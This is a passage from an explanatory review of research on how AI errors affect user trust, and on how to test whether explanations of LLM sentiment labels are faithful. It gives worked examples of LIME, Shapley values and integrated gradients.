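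The reasoning fails if a machine's errors don't depend on how hard people find the text. Suppose that good systems misread 10% of each kind of text and poor ones misread 30%. Either error then raises the probability that a system is poor from 50% to 75%, so a user who is more alarmed by the missed sarcasm is overreacting.

Researchers found this pattern in simpler machines long before today's chatbots. In two experiments, people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it made errors on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they were most likely to need it. They also performed worse overall. Misses and false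 alarms had similar effects.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call the underlying habit human projection, the belief that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, and ChatGPT's success did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. Other participants, who predicted ChatGPT's performance for money, still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. As difficulty rose, their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as predictions for a person. They also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after a hard one.

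Projection can also make people trust a system too much. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between ChatGPT and a person. ChatGPT was better on hard problems and worse on easy ones, so the best policy was to use it only for the hard ones. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". Its success on hard problems had apparently convinced some people that it must be good at easy ones too.

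Of Dreyfuss and Raux's tests, the one closest to a misreading used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting and sometimes misunderstands them. They collected pairs of real conversations in which both answers were useless but one was a less reasonable mistake. To illustrate, they imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person could have misheard the question that way. Advice on baby food is just as useless, and it's much harder to see how someone could make that mistake. About 450 parents or expecting parents saw the more reasonable mistakes, and about 450 saw the less reasonable ones.

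Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger after the unreasonable errors. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% (about 6 people) and 3.3% (about 15), respectively, went on to use Dewey. Parents had rated the paired answers as equally useless, so the difference can't come from people overlooking one kind of error, as it can with the jackets and laptops. This makes the chatbot study the best evidence for the hypothesis. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the parents who turned it down probably missed useful advice.

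Even when errors on easy cases lower people's ratings of an AI more than errors on hard ones, most of the drop can come from making an error at all. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to mark every person near a railway track. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing one who was easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more than that.

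### An experiment that found no such effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to confirm the hypothesis but did not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with forks. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it.

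In each round of bidding, a participant could earn $0.50 if the tool produced the right diagram. The participant entered the most they would pay for the attempt, and the computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid the price (not the bid) and used the tool. Otherwise they kept their money. Suppose a participant thinks the tool will succeed six times in ten, so an attempt is worth $0.30 to them on average. If they bid $0.40, they might have to pay $0.35, and if they bid $0.20, they might miss the chance to pay only $0.25. Their best bid is what they think the attempt is worth, so the method measures reliance with money at stake.

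Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161).

This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it may appear. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true gap could be about three cents, as much as bids fell after two additional errors by the tool. The bids were also rather insensitive to the tool's success rate. A bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance of success, although these participants had just watched the tool succeed nine times in ten. After five successes in ten, the implied chance was still 42%. Some participants may have bid low because they disliked gambling or doubted the instructions they had to write for the tool.

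Outside the main comparison, participants' general expectations of AI (for example, that it makes them more productive) did differ with the kind of error. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

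The researchers' explanation is that people may not mind strange errors if they can predict them. People know what a calculator can do, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. In this experiment, participants could learn that the tool failed on simple diagrams about as easily as they could learn that it failed on complex ones, especially since they saw the tasks in order of difficulty. They also saw a summary of the tool's successes and failures, so they had less to infer from the kind of error, whereas the parents who read Dewey's failed conversations had to guess how typical those were.

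Managers who use a sentiment system are probably closer to the parents' position, since few of them have a tally of right and wrong labels. Errors on easy cases may therefore matter more for sentiment than they did for diagrams, though none of these experiments tested that.

Such a reaction may not be a mistake, however. ChatGPT 3.5's errors in mathematics were unrelated to how hard people found the problems, but LLMs mostly disagree with people about texts that people also disagree about. If models do tend to misread mainly hard texts, a user has reason to worry about one that misses obvious sarcasm. The fault could be in the model or in the prompt.

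### Confident errors and slow recovery

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tracked how trust changed from one answer to the next. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated question-answering system's answer and the system's confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether it was. The questions were based on invented facts, so participants couldn't look up the answers, and the system's confidence was the only real clue.

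Normally the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so participants could learn to use its confidence as a guide. For one group, the researchers made the system wrong in all five rounds from 11 to 15, with a confidence of 70% or more. It then went back to normal for the remaining 45 rounds.

This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that saw only normal rounds. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%) and earned about 4.0 cents a round afterwards instead of 5.2. Participants could also win by betting that an answer was wrong, so the bets measure something slightly different from trust in the answers. A low bet shows that participants doubted their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, presumably because they no longer believed the confidence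 figures.

In a further experiment, the number of confident errors varied from none to nine. One error had no clear effect. Participants who saw five errors bet 5.4 cents on average up to round 40 and 5.3 cents afterwards, while those who saw none bet 6.6 and then 6.8 cents. After round 40, the five-error group judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for the group that saw none. They had learned to use the confidence figures again but still wouldn't bet as much on them as before. Seven or nine errors didn't lower bets any further, but people judged the answers less accurately.

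The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow recovery" here means slow over a few dozen answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer breaks between uses might soften the reaction, so a manager who saw five wrong labels on Monday could feel differently by Thursday.

Another group saw the opposite fault in rounds 11 to 15, when the system gave correct answers with 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell too, but by much less. The researchers mention findings that people are kinder to those who underrate themselves. Another reason is that, although both faults are strong evidence that the confidence figures are wrong, confident errors are stronger evidence. If a system's confidence matches its accuracy, five errors in a row at 85% confidence should happen about once in 13,000 tries, and five correct answers in a row at 25% confidence about once in 1,000.

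The low-confidence answers still did nearly as much harm to people's earnings, which fell to 4.2 cents a round. In the game, wrongly rejecting an answer cost as much as wrongly accepting one, but in most work the two mistakes have unequal consequences. If a sentiment system labels a message correctly but with low confidence, someone spends half a minute reading it unnecessarily, whereas if it labels an angry message positive with high confidence, the customer gets no call.

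When a sentiment system shows only a label, every misreading may look confident to the user, even when the model's probabilities would have shown that the label was uncertain.

### How far distrust spreads

The manager who found the sarcastic message could stop trusting the model on sarcasm or on everything. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia with mathematics and making the system confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. People did distinguish between the two, but the drop was more than half as large on questions where the system had done nothing unusual. The screen showed them which kind of question they were looking at, which made it easier to keep the two apart.

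Failures seem to damage trust less in everyday use. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, collected 199 failures from 107 people who used assistants such as Alexa or Siri, and interviewed 12 users at length. After a failure, people often stopped using the assistant for that task for a short time. They rebuilt their trust by using it for simple things such as playing music, or for an easier version of the same task, and then went back to the original task. The interviews excluded anyone who had given up on their assistant, because they covered only people who still used one at least once a week.

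People's reactions also depended on the kind of failure. They resented it when the assistant kept listening after they had finished, because it wasted their time. They were more forgiving when their request had two reasonable meanings, and tended to blame themselves for being unclear. One user asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning a martial arts fighter, and the assistant answered that the whisky company was founded in 1865. Customers who write ironically might be as forgiving if they knew how the system had interpreted their message, but a manager who has just lost one of those customers has less reason to be.

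The researchers also asked 88 users how much they would trust an assistant after a failure. They trusted it most to play music, less to text a colleague, and least to transfer money. This shows that trust depends on the stakes, but most people would probably rank these tasks the same way if nothing had gone wrong.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about fabricated answers from systems like ChatGPT. Of these, 49% said their trust hadn't changed, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant one. Some said their trust depended on the use. One participant trusted the information completely if "it's ok to be wrong", but only 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. The researchers conclude that fabricated answers lead people to adjust their trust to the situation and don't cause general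 mistrust.

That fairly describes many of the answers, but not all. Only 68% of those who used LLMs said they had met a fabricated answer themselves, so some people whose trust was unchanged may never have noticed one. Others learned about the problem from an example in the survey, and one of them wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. The answers are also self-reports, and the bets in the question-answering game suggest that distrust can spread further than people realise.

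Distrust seems most likely to stay limited to one kind of task when people can tell which kind the system gets wrong. A voice assistant's user, for example, knows whether they are asking for music or sending money. It is harder to limit distrust to ironic messages, because nobody can pick them out without reading them.

### How much of this carries over to sentiment

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which no LLM misread what a writer felt. In the experiments on easy errors, confident errors and recovery, the systems sorted product descriptions, solved mathematics problems, drew diagrams or answered questions.

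Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto studied trust in sentiment classifiers in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, though their classifiers were small neural networks trained on film reviews. In their first experiment, 289 people learned that a classifier was 89% accurate and then saw four of its labels. The labels were all correct, half correct or all wrong, and the researchers identified the wrong ones as errors. People trusted the classifier less when they saw wrong labels. In a second experiment, 277 people compared two classifiers, and trust in both fell in the same way. Two wrong labels reduced trust about as much as four.

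A few wrong labels can thus outweigh a good accuracy figure, even though an accuracy of 89% already implies such errors. But these participants judged a stranger's film review on a crowdwork website and had nothing to lose if the label was wrong. The experiments also didn't compare obvious misreadings with subtle ones.

People may react differently when a system misreads their own feelings. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) examined smartwatch readings that contradicted how the wearer felt. People who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch, but a reading worse than they felt sometimes worried them. Some felt better after a more positive reading, while a few felt that it dismissed their negative emotions. In earlier research described in the paper, such mismatches about stress led to mistrust, and some people stopped using the device. The study had few users, and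 a watch doesn't read text. Still, a customer whose complaint gets a cheerful automatic reply might also feel dismissed, and might think the system incompetent.

A system can lose trust even by recognising a feeling. In research described by the University of South Florida (USF, 2026), chatbots that responded to customers' emotions after a service problem often made matters worse. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise how they felt, and they judged the chatbot less competent for it. A company that sees satisfaction fall after introducing such a chatbot therefore can't assume that misreadings are the cause.

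A direct test of the easy-error hypothesis for sentiment would be fairly simple to run. *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners* (2022) had people name the emotions in photographs of faces with an AI, a robot or another person as their partner. The partner's accuracy changed during the task, and participants rated their trust after every four faces. Researchers could replace the faces with customer messages and have the partner miss obvious sarcasm for one group and subtle irony for another. They would also need to tell participants about every error, because otherwise the subtle ones would seem harmless only because nobody had noticed them.

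## What an explanation of a sentiment decision has to show

A good explanation would help a manager who finds one misclassified message work out which others to check. Properly explaining the label for even a short sentence, such as "Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season", takes quite a lot of information.

### What the monsoon sentence requires

If a model labels the sentence negative, the explanation should identify the words that mattered, presumably "great" and "monsoon". But "great" is normally praise, so the explanation also has to show how the words combined and why "great" didn't count as praise here. *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation* (Riloff, Qadir and colleagues, 2013) describes a kind of sarcasm, common on Twitter, that comes from combining a positive expression with an unpleasant situation, as in "Oh how I love being ignored".

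Writers seldom mention that the situation is unpleasant, because readers already know. A program written by Riloff and colleagues collected 46 positive expressions and 239 phrases for negative situations from sarcastic tweets. No list could cover everything that people dislike, so an explanation has to state the outside knowledge that went into the label, such as the fact that the monsoon brings months of rain. *iSarcasm* (2019), a dataset for which people explained their own sarcastic tweets, gave them a sample explanation of this kind. For "I love sleeping in airports", the sample contrasts the word "love" with how uncomfortable airports are to sleep in.

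The explanation should also make clear whose feeling the model judged, and towards what. "Negative" could mean that the writer is unhappy or that the writer thinks the plan is bad. Someone teasing a friend about their holiday may be in an excellent mood. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, two annotators gave opposite labels to a mocking message with laughing emojis, one mentioning ridicule and embarrassment and the other amusement. Their reasons suggest that they were judging different people's feelings, which nobody could have known from the labels alone.

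An explanation must also show a change to the text that would reverse the label, preferably a small one. If replacing "monsoon" with "dry" reverses the label, that suggests "monsoon" mattered to the decision. Replacing the whole sentence with "I can't wait to see Thailand" would probably reverse it too, but wouldn't show which part of the original mattered.

The explanation should also show how uncertain the reading is, since the writer could be sincere. The model's probabilities capture only part of this uncertainty, because a model can assign a high probability to one label even when human readers disagree about the sentence.

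These requirements come from how a person reads the sentence. If no knowledge about rain influenced the model's label, a faithful explanation has to show that.

### Who needs which part

A manager checking one label may have ten seconds. The most useful parts of the explanation are the words that influenced the label, the target of the sentiment and the uncertainty, because they help the manager decide whether to read the whole message.

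An analyst who studies trends needs to know what influences the model's labels across thousands of messages. Suppose the number of messages about Thailand that the model labels negative doubles every June. If the word "monsoon" alone pushes the model towards "negative", the increase may only mean that more customers are mentioning the weather. An explanation of one label can raise this suspicion but can't confirm it.

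A developer most needs the explanation to show how the model combined the words and what outside knowledge it used, because different faults need different repairs. A model that takes the rain into account but rates the writer's mood instead of the plan may only need a clearer prompt. If a model treats "great" as praise wherever the word appears, the developer may have to train it on more ironic examples or replace it.

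The customer whose ironic complaint ended up in the "positive" folder probably cares most about what would have changed the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) gives the example of a model that judges a patient to be at high risk of heart disease. The smallest change that would have led to a low-risk answer is more useful to the patient than a large one. A small change can also give the customer grounds to object. The company can hardly blame the customer if writing "Terrible idea" instead of "Great idea" would have led to a phone call.

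### Removing the words that supposedly mattered

An explanation can meet all these requirements and still be false, so researchers test explanations against the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out two widely used measures. *ERASER* is a benchmark of seven datasets, including film reviews, in which people marked the passages that support each label. The measures themselves don't use those marks. They use the probability that the model gives to its own label:

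comprehensiveness = P(label | whole text) − P(label | text without the cited words)

sufficiency = P(label | whole text) − P(label | cited words only)

If the cited words led to the label, the label's probability should fall a lot when those words are removed and only a little when all the other words are removed. Comprehensiveness measures the first drop and sufficiency measures the second, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

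Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the monsoon sentence, and the explanation cites "great" and "monsoon". Removing those words leaves "idea to go to Thailand in the season" and lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. With only the cited words, "great monsoon", the probability is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

Whether these scores are as good as they look depends on how other words would have scored. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found an average comprehensiveness of about 0.06 for words chosen at random. But those reviews are hundreds of words long, and removing any two words from a ten-word sentence could have a large effect.

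The scores also don't show how the words combined. A model that picked up the irony and a model that reacts only to "monsoon" could both produce them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind rest on the assumption that each part of a text contributes independently of the others. Irony violates that assumption, as removing the two words separately can show. The figures here are again invented:

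| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season | 0.90 |
| Idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season | 0.50 |
| Great idea to go to Thailand in the season | 0.05 |
| Idea to go to Thailand in the season | 0.35 |

"Great" raises the probability of "negative" by 0.40 when "monsoon" is present and lowers it by 0.30 when "monsoon" is absent, so no single score for "great" can express both effects. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore applies the two measures to explanations that cite single words, interactions between words, or interactions between longer passages. It removes the same number of words for each kind of explanation to keep the comparison fair.

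### Texts that nobody would write

No customer would send the message "great monsoon", so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real messages. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains that training shapes how a model responds to texts like those in its training data, but its response to a text with words removed may depend instead on chance factors, such as its random starting weights.

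They illustrate this with a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special blank token and sees how the answer changes. The blank never appeared in training, so every importance score depends on the model's answer to a token it has learned nothing about. Similarly, the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 could mean that the model relied on the missing words, or just that it responds erratically to broken sentences.

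*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how much the method of removing words can matter. In its example, a model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78, and the explanation cites "gorgeous" and "seductive". The probability falls to 0.72 if the other words are deleted and to 0.61 if they are replaced with words from other reviews. An empty review gets 0.50, so the cited words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the model's lean towards "positive" with deletion, but only 39% with replacement. They also do better than 92% of random sets of words with deletion, but only 68% with replacement.

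In experiments with seven fairly small models, whether there was evidence of faithfulness depended on which of these two methods was used in 5 of 28 comparisons. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both methods and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence than a high score on either.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on texts with missing words so that it learns to handle them. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. But the training produces a different model, so this approach can't explain the labels of a model that a company already uses. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and replaces the words an explanation cites with others that keep the text fluent.

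Removing words from texts to test an explanation also makes cheating possible. A program can detect that words are missing and answer those texts differently, while its answers to ordinary texts stay the same. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trials, without changing the model's score on the task itself. A high comprehensiveness score from a company selling a sentiment system is therefore weak evidence unless somebody else can run the test.

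### Changing a word instead

Counterfactual tests compare natural sentences, such as the monsoon sentence and its dry-season version. If the label stays negative for the dry-season version, an explanation based on the rain is wrong or omits something important.

If the label does change, the explanation could still be wrong. The new sentence doesn't contain "monsoon", so a model that associates that word with complaints would change its label too. Separating the two possibilities takes more texts:

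| Text | Label if the model picks up the irony | Label if "monsoon" alone means "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Great idea to go to Thailand in the monsoon season | Negative | Negative |
| Great idea to go to Thailand in the dry season | Positive | Positive |
| Great idea to go to Thailand when it rains for weeks | Negative | Positive |
| We loved the hills in the monsoon season | Positive | Negative |

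The obvious pair doesn't distinguish between the two models, but either of the last two texts does. A counterfactual test can therefore rule out an explanation, but it can support one only against alternatives somebody has thought of.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. Each edited review had to fit its new label and remain coherent, without unnecessary changes. Some editors made praise sarcastic by putting quotation marks around words such as "deep" and "realistic". When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 25% on average. More than one small change can usually reverse a label, so an explanation isn't wrong if it gives only one of them.

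One classifier got 79.3% of the original reviews right but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the originals had learned to use cues such as a film's genre, which the editors had no reason to change. The accuracy of BERT, an early transformer, fell less on the edited reviews.

LLMs can write counterfactuals much more cheaply than people can, but the results need checking. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, GPT-4 rewrote WhatsApp messages to reverse their sentiment. People rated 50 of the rewritten messages on how clear the reversal was, and the average score was 0.79 out of 1. When the reversal is unclear, a model that keeps its original label may well be right.

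A label can also change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises faithfulness tests for ignoring that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same text. If a model labels the monsoon sentence negative in only 36 runs out of 100, a single run on each version is weak evidence. Researchers can instead compare the label probabilities or repeat the test many times.

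### Predicting the next answer

A true explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with other texts. This property is called simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct.

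The same test works for sentiment. If the explanation for the monsoon sentence cites irony, a reader would expect the model to label "Perfect week for camping, the tent only flooded twice" as negative.

People can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, so the test needs a comparison. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

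normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 80% of the labels correctly without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

The result depends on which new texts the researchers choose. If the texts barely differ from the original, readers may not need the explanation to predict the model's judgement. If they differ too much, the prediction depends on things that the explanation doesn't cover. To predict the judgement of "Great idea to go to Patagonia in July", for example, a reader would have to guess whether the model takes into account that July is winter there.

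The result also depends on who makes the predictions. When Hong and Roth (2026) used LLMs as readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker LLM's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger one gained less partly because it already predicted well without them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from specially trained models helped weak LLM readers but made strong ones predict worse. The explanations made specific, confident claims about what would change the answer, and these were often wrong.

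Even accurate predictions don't show that an explanation is faithful. LLaMA2 rated nearly all of Buscemi and Proverbio's texts at about 8, so a reader told that "it nearly always answers 8" could predict its ratings very well without learning how it processed the monsoon sentence. A faithful account also doesn't always help readers make predictions. Hardly anyone could use a complete record of the model's activations to predict its next label.

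### Why the explanation of a misreading should look wrong

Suppose the model labels the monsoon sentence positive. A faithful explanation might be that "great" counted as praise and "monsoon" made almost no difference. Anyone who gets the joke will think this is a bad reason, so the explanation helps the manager see that the label is wrong and that other ironic messages may have the same problem. If the model instead gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as that the writer is looking forward to green hills and low prices, the manager might accept the label.

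Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither people's opinions of an explanation nor the labels people consider correct. A method should explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If people give higher marks to explanations that sound sensible, they will rate a method that accurately reports a model's misreading below one that produces a plausible but false reason.

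Some published ratings of explanations are hard to interpret. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, two people scored explanations 0 or 1 on several qualities, including "faithfulness". Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, tied for the best score on labels but came last for its explanations. The paper interprets this as a gap between accurate labels and good reasoning. But the raters could not observe what had produced the labels, so they could not tell whether Mistral-7B had reached correct labels in a crude way and reported it accurately, or had reached them in a sensible way and explained them badly.

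A silly explanation isn't necessarily faithful. A method that highlights words at random will produce silly explanations for correct labels as well as for misreadings.

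## Word highlights and the model's own written reasons

Most tools that explain a sentiment judgement either colour the words of the text or show a few sentences of reasons. The colours are usually green for words that pushed the score towards "positive" and red for those that pushed it towards "negative". They are based on an attribution, a score for each word that a program calculates from the model's behaviour. The written reasons are a self-explanation, which the model generates in the same way as any other text. Both can be wrong, for different reasons, and still look convincing.

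### How a program scores the words

Suppose a model scores texts from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and only two parts of the monsoon sentence affect the score. The numbers are invented:

| What the text contains | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Neither "great idea" nor "monsoon" | 0 |
| "Great idea" only | +0.8 |
| "Monsoon" only | −0.1 |
| Both | −0.7 |

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, removes one part of the sentence and records the change in score. The full sentence scores −0.7. Without "great idea" it would score −0.1, so "great idea" gets −0.7 − (−0.1) = −0.6. Without "monsoon" it would score 0.8, so "monsoon" gets −0.7 − 0.8 = −1.5. Together they come to −2.1, three times the score they are supposed to explain, because removing either part ends the clash between them and occlusion therefore counts the clash twice.

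LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes words in many combinations. It makes copies of the text with random words missing, gets the model's score for each copy, and looks for the simple sum of word weights that best reproduces those scores. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

Here *z* is one copy of the text, and f(z) is the model's score for it. z₁ is 1 if the copy still contains the first word and 0 if not, and so on for the other words. π(z) is larger for copies more similar to the original. The weights w₁ to wₙ become the highlights.

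If all four versions in the table count equally, the best fit has w₀ = 0.35, with +0.1 for "great idea" and −0.8 for "monsoon". For the full sentence this gives −0.35, half of the model's −0.7, and the fit is also off by 0.35 on each of the other three versions. A fit this poor suggests that the model doesn't simply add up the words, but the colours don't show how poor the fit is.

The weights also depend on π. If a copy counts twice as much for each of the two cues it keeps, "great idea" gets −0.13 and "monsoon" −1.03. This turns "great idea" from green to red, although the model is the same. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) point out in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models* that LIME's scores can even differ between two runs on the same text, because LIME picks the copies at random.

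Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players and the model's score is the winnings. A program adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each word makes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with word i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*. Here *n* is the number of words in the text, |S| is the number of words in *S*, and v(S) is the model's score when only the words in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the *n* words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

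Two cues can be added in only two orders. "Great idea" changes the score by +0.8 if it is added first and by −0.6 if it is added after "monsoon", an average of +0.1. "Monsoon" changes it by −0.1 if added first and by −1.5 if added second, an average of −0.8. The two averages add up to −0.7, the combined effect of both cues. Occlusion and LIME don't guarantee this match. But the ten words of the full sentence form 1,024 sets, and twenty words form more than a million, so SHAP, the usual software for this, generally estimates the values from a sample of sets.

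Integrated gradients don't remove words. Instead, a program starts from a blank text and gradually moves the numbers that represent each word to their real values. At each step it measures how sensitive the score is to each number:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

xᵢ is the real value of number *i* and x′ᵢ its value in the blank text. α runs from 0 (the blank text) to 1 (the real one), and the derivative is the sensitivity of the score *F*. A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all its numbers.

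In the example, let *a* and *b* run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "great idea" and "monsoon". The simplest formula that fits the table is F = 0.8a − 0.1b − 1.4ab. As *a* and *b* rise together from 0 to 1, the sensitivity to "great idea" falls steadily from +0.8 to −0.6, with an average of +0.1. The sensitivity to "monsoon" falls from −0.1 to −1.5, with an average of −0.8. These averages equal the Shapley values only because the formula is so simple. Integrated gradients give only the averages, so they don't show that the sensitivity to "great idea" changes sign a little over halfway, after which more praise lowers F.

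The method also needs access to the model's internals, which users of closed models such as ChatGPT don't have. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes such methods as nearly impossible to use on LLMs that are very large and often proprietary.

### The reversal that highlights hide

A very different model can produce the same highlights without reversing the sentiment of any phrase. It could treat "great idea" as weakly positive and "monsoon" as strongly negative, and add the two.

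| | Model that reverses praise | Model that only adds |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with "great idea" only | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Score with "monsoon" only | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Score with both | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Shapley value of "great idea" | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Shapley value of "monsoon" | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The model that only adds up word scores will mislabel a review from a happy guest who loved the hills in the monsoon season, while the other model probably won't. But the highlights for both models show pale green on "great idea" and dark red on "monsoon". A manager who sees them will naturally conclude that the model treats "monsoon" as a negative word, which is true of only one of the two.

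An interaction term records the reversal that the highlights hide:

interaction = v(both) − v("great idea" only) − v("monsoon" only) + v(neither)

For the model that reverses praise, this is −0.7 − 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = −1.4, so the reversal has a larger effect than either word alone. For the model that only adds, it is −0.7 − 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.

For a whole sentence, interaction methods average this difference over many choices of the other words, so they need many more calls to the model. They also produce many more numbers. The monsoon sentence has 10 words but 45 pairs, and a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs. To capture a reversal that depends on three words, a method must score triples, and the review has over a million of them. Software can be set to show only the strongest interactions, but somebody has to decide how many are enough.

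Even a strong interaction shows only that two words jointly affected the model's judgement. A model could produce −1.4 because it has learned about tropical rain, or only because its training data included many sarcastic posts containing both "great idea" and "monsoon".

Another way to handle combinations is to treat phrases as units. Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, did this with SHAP on a version of BERT fine-tuned for sentiment. They calculated values for the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and for the encoder, which mixes in context. In one review, the phrase "a fresh, quirky charm", describing the actors, got a negative value at the embedding layer, but a longer phrase containing it got a strongly positive value at the encoder.

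Thogesan and colleagues explain the negative value by saying that the embedding layer associates such descriptions with criticism. That could be right, but the SHAP values don't show it, and a random quirk of the model would produce the same values. Thogesan and colleagues also add up the values from different layers, so opposite values can cancel out, much as the two effects of "great idea" do in the invented example.

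### When the model supplies the scores itself

A written explanation can say that "great idea" is mocking because of the monsoon, which word highlights can't show. Mayne and colleagues give this as an advantage of written explanations, since LIME and SHAP assume that the effects of individual words add up. However, a written explanation is useful only if it correctly describes how the model reached its judgement.

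Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, made an early direct comparison of self-explanations and attribution methods on sentiment. They had ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews and score every word from −1 to 1. ChatGPT gave the scores before the label in one version and after it in the other. The researchers compared these scores with those from occlusion and LIME on five measures of faithfulness, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

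No method outperformed all the others. When ChatGPT gave the label before its explanation, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for its own scores, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes for each sentence, while ChatGPT produced its scores along with the label and with almost no extra computation, so on this evidence self-explanations seem the more practical choice.

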